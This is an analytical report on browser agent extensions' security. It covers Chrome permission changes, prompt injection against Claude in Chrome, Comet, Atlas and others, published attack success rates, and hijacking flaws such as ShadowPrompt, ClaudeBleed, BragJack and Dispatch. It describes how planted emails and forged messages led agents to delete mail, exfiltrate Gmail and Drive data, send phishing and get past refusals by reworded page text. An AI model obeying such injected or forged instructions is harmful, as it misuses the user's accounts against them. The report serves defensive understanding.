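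The change also created a security risk. Mehta (2026), in *Google is about to delete some of your favorite Chrome extensions forever*, pointed out that people could keep their old extensions by staying on Chrome 138 or earlier, but neither the extensions nor the browser would get updates. By early November 2026, Chrome had reached version 157, which alone fixed 213 security flaws, seven of them critical. Someone who stays on an old version of Chrome to keep an ad blocker is probably worse off than someone using a current browser with either manifest version. Mehta also suggested switching to a browser that still supports the old extensions, such as Firefox, which is much safer.

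Request blocking is the clearest example of a redesign that reduces an extension's access while still letting it do its job. It works because an ad blocker can give the browser its rules in advance. Most of an agent's work can't be written as rules in advance because it depends on what is on the page. For example, an agent has to read an invoice to know which number to copy. A company could write some of an agent's limits as rules, such as a list of addresses its tabs may never load, but the agent would still need access to read and click on pages.

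### Access on click by default

In October 2026, Chrome was testing a change to the default for extensions' site access, which it had kept since 2018. Pixel Magazine's *Chrome prepara mudança séria nas permissões das extensões* (2026), relaying a report by Android Police, described a prompt that appears when someone installs an extension. The user can allow access only when they click the extension or to all sites all the time, with the first option preselected. The test was in Canary, and Google had not announced a date for a wider release.

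Three years earlier, Google had seemed to favor the opposite approach. Vincent (2023), in *Default host permission grants during installation*, asked the Chrome team about designs it had shown at a conference. The designs let users choose an extension's access during installation, but all of them appeared to select every site by default. Vincent had helped announce Manifest V3, and he wanted to know what developers should prepare for.

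The default matters because many people accept an installer's default settings. With access on click, a new extension that secretly collects browsing data would get little from a user who rarely clicks it. An attacker who bought the extension later would have the same narrow access. This default could be the most effective change since the original design, at least for extensions that don't need to run all the time.

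It would also confuse users. Pixel Magazine noted that an ad blocker, grammar checker or password manager would appear broken until the user clicked it or changed the setting. People would then learn to select all sites for anything important. Developers would presumably tell them to, and a fake ad blocker could give the same instructions as a real one and sound just as reasonable.

Google was also experimenting with placing a new extension's icon on the toolbar automatically. That would make access on click more practical, because users can't easily click an icon that Chrome has hidden in a menu.

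At the prompt, someone who wants an agent extension to work on three sites would have to choose between access that is too narrow and access that is far too broad. Most would probably choose all sites, because an agent that stops whenever it changes tabs isn't much use. Chrome's settings allow a site list, but the user would have to look for it afterward. Adding that third choice to the prompt would help agents more than it would help ad blockers, which need access to every site.

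The prompt appears only at installation, so people who already have an extension, including Claude in Chrome's millions of users, wouldn't see the new choice unless they reinstalled it.

### The debugger permission

Chrome 155, released in October 2026, restricted the debugger permission, which some agent extensions need. The change affected companies that manage their employees' browsers through Chrome policies. Administrators could previously block an extension on a payroll page or finance system and let it work everywhere else. According to TecStudio's *Google recua de regra do Chrome 155 que quebrava extensões em empresas* (2026), the permission now stopped working entirely if the company had blocked even one site or had turned off screen capture to protect confidential data.

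Google probably chose a strict rule because an extension that can control a tab's traffic, code and contents is hard to confine to certain sites, and a company that blocks a payroll page presumably wants the block to work. Chrome had made a narrower change a few versions earlier. According to Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 151)*, extensions that add features to the developer tools can no longer fetch network records from blocked addresses, but they can still fetch them from other sites.

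The stricter rule broke extensions that companies used for testing, automation and connecting internal systems. It also conflicted with Google's *Managing extensions in your enterprise guide*, which recommends that most organizations manage extensions by their permissions and the sites they can reach, instead of keeping long lists of approved and forbidden extensions. A company that followed this advice had probably blocked at least one site, and so would lose every extension that used the debugger.

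Google withdrew the rule after complaints from administrators and developers. *Google rolls back strict Chrome 155 extension restrictions following feedback* (Cubbins, 2026) reported the reversal on November 5. Google sent the correction to browsers from its servers, so most affected users only had to restart Chrome. It plans to try again with a more flexible rule and has advised developers of internal extensions to move to narrower tools in the meantime.

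The rule would presumably have disabled much of Claude in Chrome on the affected computers, since the extension relies on the debugger permission. A company would have had to choose between protecting its payroll page and letting employees use the agent on other sites. Because the rule was withdrawn, it can do both. A company's block is one of the stronger limits on an agent, because the browser enforces it, it covers the debugger, and neither the model nor the employee can lift it. People using unmanaged browsers at home don't normally have an equivalent.

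Google's advice to use narrower tools is difficult for an agent's developer to follow. Without the debugger, the agent would have to use ordinary scripts to click and type, and some sites would ignore that input. Google could solve part of this problem with a new permission that allowed realistic clicks and typing on approved sites but gave no access to network traffic or page code. Agents could then stop using the debugger, and Google could restrict it without breaking them.

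## When web page text is taken as an instruction

An agent extension has to read text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can misuse it without taking it over. Before Anthropic opened its Chrome pilot in August 2025, its testers put a malicious email in an inbox and had Claude process the mail. The email was made to look like it came from the user's employer, and it said that emails needed to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, new safeguards then stopped this particular attack.

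### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because a model receives its input as one long sequence, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of every page the agent opens. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. But the labels are part of the same input, and convincing text on a page can sometimes outweigh them.

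A browser agent acts with the user's logins, so mistaking page text for an instruction can do far more harm than a bad answer from a chatbot. A page can get around the same-origin policy if the agent follows its text and opens the user's mail, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Vardanyan describes a 2025 demonstration by the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser to Perplexity's Comet. The user asked Comet only to summarize a page, but text the user couldn't see led it to fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

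Attackers don't need to choose individual victims. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic pointed out that someone could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that summarized it. Attackers can also put malicious instructions where people seldom look, such as in a hidden form field or a tab's title.

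### Why the older repair doesn't carry over

Legitimate extensions had a similar problem long before they contained AI models. When an extension copied a page title, the browser could run part of it as code. Developers can fix this flaw completely by inserting the title with a function that treats everything as plain text, so the browser only displays the title, whatever it contains.

Databases have a similar protection. A program sends the command with a blank where the customer's name belongs, then sends the name separately, so the database never runs the name as part of the command.

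Both fixes rely on separate channels for code and data, which natural language lacks. In an email, "Send the signed form to accounts" is only content if the user wants a summary, but it may be a legitimate instruction if the user has told the agent to deal with the message. An agent also can't ignore every command on a web page, since checkout pages and help articles contain commands the user may want it to follow.

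### Training and screening

Developers have no exact rule to prevent this mistake, so they try to make it rarer. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it trains Claude on simulated web content containing injected instructions and rewards it for refusing them, including those that sound official or urgent. It also keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

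Two other checks operate around the model. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan the content of each page or email before Claude acts on it. If a probe finds a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user if necessary. Then the action classifier compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for.

The action classifier should work best when the attacker wants an action very different from the user's task, such as sharing a folder during an inbox summary. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the page supplies a false account number, the classifier has much less evidence of an attack, because the user did request a payment. Probes may miss this attack too, since the invoice need not contain any suspicious instruction.

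Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This gives the model a clearer signal about which text came from outside, but the protection still depends on how the model responds to that signal.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser use, but it tested its own products and has changed the tests several times.

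| Date and model | Attacks | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot extension | 123 test cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026, Opus 5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | Fixed, 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

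Anthropic measured the August 2025 figures, which are now out of date, in a mode where Claude acted without asking for approval. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to zero. That November, Anthropic tested with an automated attacker that could try and combine many known techniques. Against it, the pilot's safeguards lowered the rate for Sonnet 4, an older model, only from 13.8% to 10.7%. The improved safeguards brought it down to 2.0%.

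Each rate in the table depends on the attacks used in that test, so the table isn't reliable evidence of a steady fall. With the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time. When Anthropic later tried stronger attacks on the same model with safeguards from that time, 16.7% of those that reached it succeeded. The setups weren't identical, but the earlier rate seems to have been low mostly because the attacks were weaker.

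Anthropic ran several models on the newer test, and the results still show progress since then. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With probes and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low-severity.

In the September test, Anthropic took attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and applied them unchanged to newer models. It chose scenarios in which the model would always encounter the attack. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product with access to the browser. Cowork always has probes on, so users never get the version without safeguards. Fable 5.1 has had a successor since November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the successor's system card.

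If the attempts were independent, no successes in 1,100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten attempts in one scenario provide less evidence than single attempts in ten different scenarios. If we count only the 110 scenarios, as many as 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to a series of ten attempts. New kinds of attack could succeed more often than either figure suggests.

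The attackers in the September browser test couldn't learn from their failures. A harder test of coding agents in the same system card suggests that learning from failures can help attackers a lot. The testing firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them. Even with probes, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

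Anthropic considers that test much more favorable to the attacker than real life, where attackers usually can't practice on the target and repeated attempts may expose them. In the run without probes, attacks succeeded only against Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Fable 5.1's safety filters blocks a request. Those successes still count because users would get Opus 4.8's answers too. Results also vary widely by task. When agents operated desktop programs, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1.

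Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google come from other settings. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of attacks that an automated system delivered directly in chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is closer to an agent's situation. The security vendor NeuralTrust noted that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness against attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 against attacks through function calls. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9% of the function-call attacks succeeded. OpenAI has since released newer models.

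The Fable 5.1 system card includes Gray Swan's results for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The attacks were a fixed set covering coding, tool use and desktop control, and Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 9.2% chance of success against Gemini 3.7 Flash and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. For most models from other companies, the chance was between 24% and 53%. Because Gray Swan ran the tests, the results are more independent than Anthropic's browser figures, although Anthropic chose to publish them.

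### Attacks on real products

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. One was Claude in Chrome, which is an extension. The other four (Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge) are built-in agents, so the weakness doesn't depend on running as an extension.

In each case, ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link misled the agent. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that a user's request for an inbox summary was enough to start the attack on Claude. The attackers obtained the contents of the user's Gmail, gained access to the entire Google Drive, and took over accounts including Slack. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Comet leaked the contents of an unlocked password manager, and Atlas sent phishing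 messages from the user's WhatsApp account.

Zenity had told all five companies before the talk. Some issued patches, while others declined, saying the behavior was intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got around the block twice. Notebookcheck didn't say which of the other companies issued patches and which declined. OpenAI was already due to shut down Atlas on August 9.

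LayerX published a similar finding in July 2026. A web page was presented as a game, and the agents treated a real request for sensitive data as part of the fiction. All six products LayerX tested were vulnerable, including Claude's extension, Atlas and Comet, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026). LayerX had reported the problem to the developers in October 2025. LayerX said OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic attempted a fix that didn't fully stop the demonstrated attack, and Perplexity closed the report without a fix.

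LayerX and Zenity both benefit from making AI agents look dangerous, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack fails. LayerX's original tests were also at least nine months old when it published them, and the AI companies had replaced some of the models by then. But these demonstrations can expose weaknesses that an AI company's own tests missed, because the company has to sample from all possible attacks, while Zenity needed to find only one for each product.

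### A small chance, many times

Even a low success rate becomes a problem if an agent encounters enough attacks. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate and n is the number of attacks.

| Success rate per attack | At least one success in 10 attacks | In 100 | In 1,000 |
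|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The success rate is per attack encountered, not per page visited, and most pages contain no attack. As an invented example, suppose an agent reads 50 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. The agent would meet about two attacks a year, and at a 1% success rate, its user would have a roughly 2% chance of being successfully attacked that year. Many people would accept that risk, but among a million such users there would be about 18,000 successful attacks a year.

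The independence assumption can make the risk to one user look too high. A model that recognizes an attack once will often recognize it again, so repeating the attack adds little risk. In Anthropic's September test, the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards were in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect successes in about 26 scenarios.

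Results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, show the same effect more strongly. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 25 would almost certainly succeed. But the chance of at least one success after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later desktop tests, so every attempt probably failed in the other three. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

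The same assumption can also make the risk look too low. Real attackers change what they send when an attempt fails, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. One successful attack can also set up another. Zenity showed that an attacker could plant false entries in the browser's history, which the agent would later treat as facts about the user.

Failures are likely to affect many users at once because their agents run on the same few models. A malicious email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. The number of victims could stay low for months, then jump in an afternoon when someone finds an effective attack. A company that monitors its service might notice the jump and block the attack quickly, but an attack on a few valuable accounts would be much harder to detect.

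### Planning without reading the page

Another kind of defense tries to separate instructions from data, which natural language doesn't do. It splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads web pages but can't take actions or change the plan. Ordinary code carries out the plan and passes limited pieces of information between the two.

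Suppose a user asks an agent to copy an invoice total into an expense form. The planning model would specify the supplier's portal, the value to find and the form to fill in. The reading model would read the invoice, but the code would accept only an amount of money from that model. A malicious instruction on the invoice could still cause the reading model to return the wrong amount, but it couldn't make the agent open the user's mail, because the reading model's output can't add steps to the plan.

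Microsoft's FIDES, a related system that PYMNTS mentions among the industry's defenses, tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. A rule could, for example, forbid sending private data to an address that came from a web page. Persuasive text on the page doesn't weaken such a rule the way it can weaken a classifier's judgment, but someone still has to write the right rules and label the information correctly.

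Many useful tasks, however, can't be planned without reading the page. If a user asks an agent to handle today's email, the next step depends on what the messages contain. The planner can request a new plan after each message, but if it receives the message's text, the attacker can influence it again. If it receives only a label from a fixed list, such as "meeting request" or "invoice," it stays protected but can't handle anything the developer didn't anticipate. This approach therefore suits repetitive office work better than it suits a general-purpose assistant.

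### Lower rates or firm limits

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection," wrote in August 2025 that he expected the whole idea of an agent extension to be "fatally flawed." In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with being open about the risks but didn't change his mind, and he doubted that users could make good decisions about those risks. The next day, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

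Models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully," in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. The following month, Anthropic said its improved defenses made it confident enough to make Claude in Chrome generally available.

Vardanyan objects that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking and company systems. He wants specialized agents whose limits are written in code, so that a misled model can't cross them. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury similarly said of the attacks at Black Hat, "This is not a bug we can patch away."

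Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that better models alone will solve prompt injection. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent was immune, and OpenAI acknowledged the following month that the problem might never be fully solved. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as the security vendor Penligent describes it, is to design agents so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much freedom to give an agent whose failure rate is low against known attacks but unknown against untried ones.

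The acceptable success rate for these attacks should depend on what the agent can do. A very low rate may be good enough for sorting newsletters, where the user can undo a mistake. It is a poor basis for letting an agent transfer money or share a whole drive, because one successful attack could do more harm than years of convenience would make up for. For those actions, there is a strong case for limits outside the model even if the measured rate is zero. But such limits can't remove every risk from a broadly useful agent, since an attacker may want the same action as the user, only with a different recipient.

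## When other software gives the agent its orders

Prompt injection works through text that an agent reads during a task. An attacker who can send the agent a task directly doesn't need to plant such text, because the agent treats the attacker's words as the user's own request. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers described several ways to do this to Claude in Chrome, and similar ways to hijack AI assistants built into four browsers.

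Most defenses against prompt injection don't help much here. Anthropic's probes scan pages and emails, but a forged task arrives as if the user had typed it. The action classifier checks Claude's actions against the request, and a harmful action can match a request that an attacker wrote.

All the cases below are demonstrations, and the researchers reported no real attacks that used these flaws. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because a hijacked agent's activity can look like normal browsing, as TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) points out.

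### Why a website can start a task

Claude in Chrome accepts some messages from claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. Anthropic built this connection for the extension's introduction, in which a new user can click a button on the site and watch Claude do a practice task. The extension's manifest lists the site as an allowed sender, and Chrome labels each message with its origin.

The label is reliable. Lee, Keum and colleagues explain in *Site Isolation is Dead* that the browser keeps its own record of each page's origin, so a page can't claim to be another site even if an attacker has broken into the process that displays it. But code from several authors can run in the same origin. Any extension with access to claude.ai can put a script in the site's pages. Chrome normally keeps such scripts apart from the site's own code, but it also lets an extension run a script as part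 of the page. The agent extension then can't tell that script's messages from Anthropic's.

Suppose a hotel receptionist adds a charge to a guest's bill whenever someone orders from the phone in the guest's room. The phone system always shows the right room number, but a visitor can still pick up the phone and order champagne at the guest's expense. The receptionist is a confused deputy, with the authority to charge the guest but no way to know who is placing the order. A more accurate phone display wouldn't help, because the room number is already correct.

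Any extension with access to all sites can run scripts on claude.ai, so many extensions could act as the visitor. Most are presumably legitimate, but a legitimate extension can get a new owner or contain a flaw that lets someone else use its access.

### ShadowPrompt

Koi reported the first of these flaws to Anthropic on December 26, 2025, and named it ShadowPrompt. If a person who had Claude in Chrome visited a malicious website, the site could send Claude any task without a click or a permission prompt. The attack didn't require a malicious extension. Claude in Chrome had more than three million users at the time.

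The extension accepted tasks from every subdomain of claude.ai, meaning any address ending in ".claude.ai". One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from automated programs, written by another company, Arkose Labs. The current version was sound, but an old version was still online and could run text from an outside website as code. An attacker could use it to run a script on an address that the extension trusted.

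In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site obtained a lasting access token for the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi did not give the flaw a numerical severity score, but it is hard to think of a much worse flaw in an agent extension, because the user only had to open a page.

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On January 15, 2026, it released a version that accepted tasks only from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still at risk while the faulty CAPTCHA was online. Reopening it was sensible, since Chrome may delay updates to an agent extension that is rarely idle. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on February 19, and Koi confirmed on February 24 that both fixes worked.

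Koi praised Anthropic's response. After the fix, the extension no longer trusted messages from the outside company's code or anything else on the subdomains, but it still treated any script on claude.ai itself as the user.

### ClaudeBleed

LayerX reported that remaining problem on April 27, 2026, under the name ClaudeBleed. This time the attacker needed an extension in the victim's browser. LayerX built one that ran a script on claude.ai and sent tasks to Claude. In its tests, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider, sent emails, and copied code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarized the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

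LayerX described its extension as having no permissions, but Chrome normally still shows an install warning for the sites where an extension runs scripts. Here the warning would need to mention only claude.ai. Someone who would hesitate to give an unknown extension access to their email might not worry about giving it access to a chatbot site, and might never guess that this could also give it access to their email.

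Claude consistently refused some orders, such as sharing a company's Drive files with people outside the company. The researchers then changed the wording on the page so Claude misunderstood what a button would do. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told CyberScoop, in *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, that this was the most sophisticated part of the attack, because the agent's actions looked legitimate from the inside. LayerX also found that a script could forge some of the user's approvals, because the extension did not tie each approval to a particular action.

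Anthropic replied on April 28 that it already knew about the problem from an earlier report and that the next version would remove the part of the extension that handled these messages, which would have been a clean fix. But the version it released on May 6 kept the message channel open and added approval requests in the side panel.

These requests stopped the original attack in the default mode, because other extensions can't reach into the side panel and press its buttons. They didn't protect users who had allowed Claude to act without asking. LayerX also found a way to start a session in that mode even when the user had chosen to approve actions. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* concluded that the fix had not addressed the root cause.

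LayerX called ClaudeBleed a critical design flaw but published no numerical score. Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, so the public account of how it responded to the flaw comes from LayerX, which sells browser security.

### A fixed list of tasks

Anthropic later made a more effective change in response to ClaudeBleed. The website could no longer send its own text to the extension and could start only nine tasks written into the extension. According to The Hacker News, three were practice tasks, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. An attacker could no longer tell Claude to send a particular file to a particular person.

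But another extension could still start the nine tasks. The fix had changed what could be asked, "but not who could ask it," according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). Claude in Chrome was supposed to start a task when the user clicked a button on claude.ai, but Manifold found that it also accepted clicks generated by a script.

Manifold reported the flaw on May 21 and published its findings in July. It scored the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user has to approve the task, and 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without asking.

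The higher score seems inflated. Manifold showed that a script on the page could start a task, but neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar describes a way for the attacker to receive what Claude then reads. The direct damage might be an unwanted change to a Salesforce record, or a Gmail task that unsubscribes the user from newsletters. The flaw would be more dangerous combined with prompt injection, since an attacker could email the victim a malicious instruction and then start the task that reads the inbox.

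Browsers mark clicks that ordinary scripts produce, so the extension could reject them. Manifold said this would take one line of code. The fix is worthwhile, but an extension with the debugger permission can produce clicks that pass as real, and one that controls the page might trick the user into clicking. Like the fixed list, the check limits what an attacker can do but doesn't establish who sent the request.

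Manifold's second finding was that a setting in the side panel's internal address could start Claude in the mode where it acts without asking, before the user saw any warning. Only Claude in Chrome could create such an address, so outsiders had no direct way to exploit the setting. Anthropic classified the report as informational because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. That reasoning holds as long as no other flaw exposes the setting. LayerX had started a session without approvals only weeks earlier, so Manifold had good reason to want a second barrier.

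Anthropic acknowledged both reports within a day and then closed them. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged clicks and "remains open pending a complete fix." Anthropic had marked its internal report on the subject resolved before June 9. Manifold still found the same code in version 1.0.80, released on July 7, and The Hacker News confirmed this by inspecting that version itself. As of July 14, Anthropic had neither released a patch nor responded publicly.

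Anthropic does not seem to have announced a fix since then. It took the extension out of beta in late August, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) highlighted the extension's defenses against prompt injection, which is a different problem. Anthropic may have fixed the click handling in an ordinary update without mentioning it.

### BragJack and the Gemini panel

The same mistake affects built-in agents. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security, which sells computer protection, published a set of attacks called BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that a single extension could hijack Claude in Chrome and the assistants built into Google Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon.

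Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can see pages or take actions and that follows orders from one trusted web page belonging to the company. Weizman's extension altered that page. It needed two permissions, one to change web pages and one to modify network traffic. Ad blockers request both for good reasons, so neither would make an extension look unusual.

The oldest was the Chrome attack, which Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported to Google on October 23, 2025. Google's Gemini assistant runs as a web page, which a person can open in an ordinary tab or in a panel that Chrome provides. An extension is allowed to alter the page in a tab, and doing so gives it no special powers. In the panel, Chrome gives the same page access to local files, the camera, the microphone and screenshots. The flaw let an extension alter the page there too, and so use powers that Chrome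 had never granted the extension.

In Unit 42's demonstration, the user only had to open the Gemini panel. Google fixed the flaw, listed as CVE-2026-0628, in early January 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

The Hacker News published Forever Security's comparison of the five products. The main results were:

| | Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
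|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read local files | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtain browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Severity score | 8.8 | None | 4.2 | None | None |
| Bounty paid | $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $900 | $600 |

Comet, a browser that Perplexity designed around its agent, had the worst result. An attacker who hijacked the agent could read any file on the computer. The attack on Claude in Chrome gave no direct access to files or the camera, probably in part because Claude is an extension and Chrome limits what extensions can do. A browser's maker can give its own assistant almost any power. But Edge and Opera Neon also have built-in agents, and their results were the same as Claude's, so their makers apparently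 gave their agents less power than Perplexity did, or guarded it better.

A product marked "No" in the table may still have the ability. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots as part of its normal work, so its "No" for screenshots presumably means the attacker couldn't collect them directly. Someone who controls the agent can still have it read a page and send the contents somewhere.

The severity scores are a poor guide to how the products differ. Edge's flaw let an attacker control an agent that may have access to the user's logged-in accounts. Chrome's flaw didn't, yet its score was more than twice as high. Bounties depend on each company's budget and rules as well as the seriousness of the flaw, so although Anthropic's $600 bounty was a twelfth of Comet's, its flaw wasn't necessarily a twelfth as serious.

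Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reported that Google and Microsoft had issued patches and that Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic had paid bounties. The payments suggest that those three companies accepted the findings, but don't establish that they fixed the flaws. The flaws in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no catalog numbers, and the evidence for those three attacks comes from Forever Security alone.

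### From the browser to the computer

In November, Weizman published a related flaw in Dispatch, a feature that lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop runs outside the browser and can carry out commands on the computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, so an extension that controlled the site could give orders to the desktop agent. In a test, the researchers got the agent to install and run a harmless program. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that a logged-in session doesn't prove that the user authorized a command on their machine.

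The attack worked only if the person had turned on Dispatch, had the desktop app open and had logged in to both the app and the website. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) noted that the researchers had tested it on a single computer. They also described, but didn't demonstrate, a version in which an extension on a home computer reaches a work laptop through a shared Claude account.

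Anthropic accepted the report as valid on May 19 and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. According to the researchers, Anthropic said in October that it planned to retire Dispatch by about the end of that month. In early November the feature was closed to new users, but according to Anthropic's help page, some existing users could still keep it "for now," and Weizman wrote that the flaw remained exploitable. He also believes two other Claude features share the design but has not yet published a test of them.

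Anthropic treated the ClaudeBleed report, Manifold's report of forged clicks and the Dispatch report as duplicates of problems it already knew about, so it seems to have understood the underlying weakness by the spring of 2026. The weakness may be hard to remove because it is part of useful features. People want to start a task on a website or a phone and have an agent elsewhere finish it, and removing that connection would immediately disappoint honest users.

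### What a malicious extension could do anyway

A skeptic could reply that an extension with access to every site doesn't need to hijack an agent, since conventional extensions can already do most of the same harm. Unit 42 also acknowledges that researchers often find extension-based attacks uninteresting because the victim has to install something first.

The objection is mostly right about Claude in Chrome when an extension has that much access. Hijacking Claude would save the attacker some work, but the user would already be in serious trouble, so the malicious extension is the first risk to worry about.

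The objection is weaker when the extension has narrower access. In ClaudeBleed, a script on one chatbot site gave access to the user's email, files and private code on other sites. An extension would normally need Chrome's permission for each of those sites, and a new request would trigger a warning, but going through Claude avoided both. An extension limited to claude.ai could therefore do far more than its permissions implied.

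Ordinary web access also doesn't explain the attacks that reached beyond web pages. An extension normally can't turn on the camera without the user's consent or read arbitrary files, and it can't run commands on a second machine. The Gemini panel and Comet gave an attacker some of these powers, and Dispatch extended the attacker's reach from the browser to the operating system. The objection doesn't apply to ShadowPrompt, because any website could use it.

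*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) separates bugs, which companies can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. The distinction is useful, but the two affect each other. An otherwise modest messaging bug becomes much more serious when the agent has access to a person's email and bank.

### Finding out who sent the order

An agent extension can avoid most of this by accepting instructions only through its own side panel. Other extensions can't put scripts there, so an instruction typed in the panel is much better evidence of what the user wants than a message from a website.

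Lee and colleagues recommend this repair after studying two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, including Nanobrowser. Eight of the nine products accepted forged instructions. The exception, WebPilot, could only summarize pages, but it still exposed stored data such as chat histories to a second attack. In one demonstration, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account, using details from the victim's earlier conversations with the agent.

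These attacks were harder to carry out than the ones on Claude. The researchers assumed that a malicious website had already exploited a browser bug to take control of the process that displayed its page, and they tested this with known bugs in an older version of Chromium. As with Claude, the background code acted on instructions without checking where they came from. Lee and colleagues propose that it compare the browser's label for the sender with the address of the extension's own panel. A website can't forge that label, even after taking over its page's process.

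The check works because only the extension's own code can run in the panel. After January, Claude in Chrome also checked the origin, but the origin it checked for was a website where other extensions could run code.

After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, the makers of BrowserOS, an agentic browser, redesigned it to pass instructions through a small server on the user's computer. The redesign made the attack easier. It still didn't verify the sender, and the researchers found that a malicious web page could send instructions to the server without first exploiting a browser bug.

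LayerX suggests two ways for an agent extension to keep accepting instructions from outside. It could require a digital signature on each request, or accept messages only from particular extensions and not from websites. The second is fairly simple because every extension has its own ID, which Chrome reports to the receiver. It would work between two extensions from the same company, but not for instructions from a website, which has no such ID.

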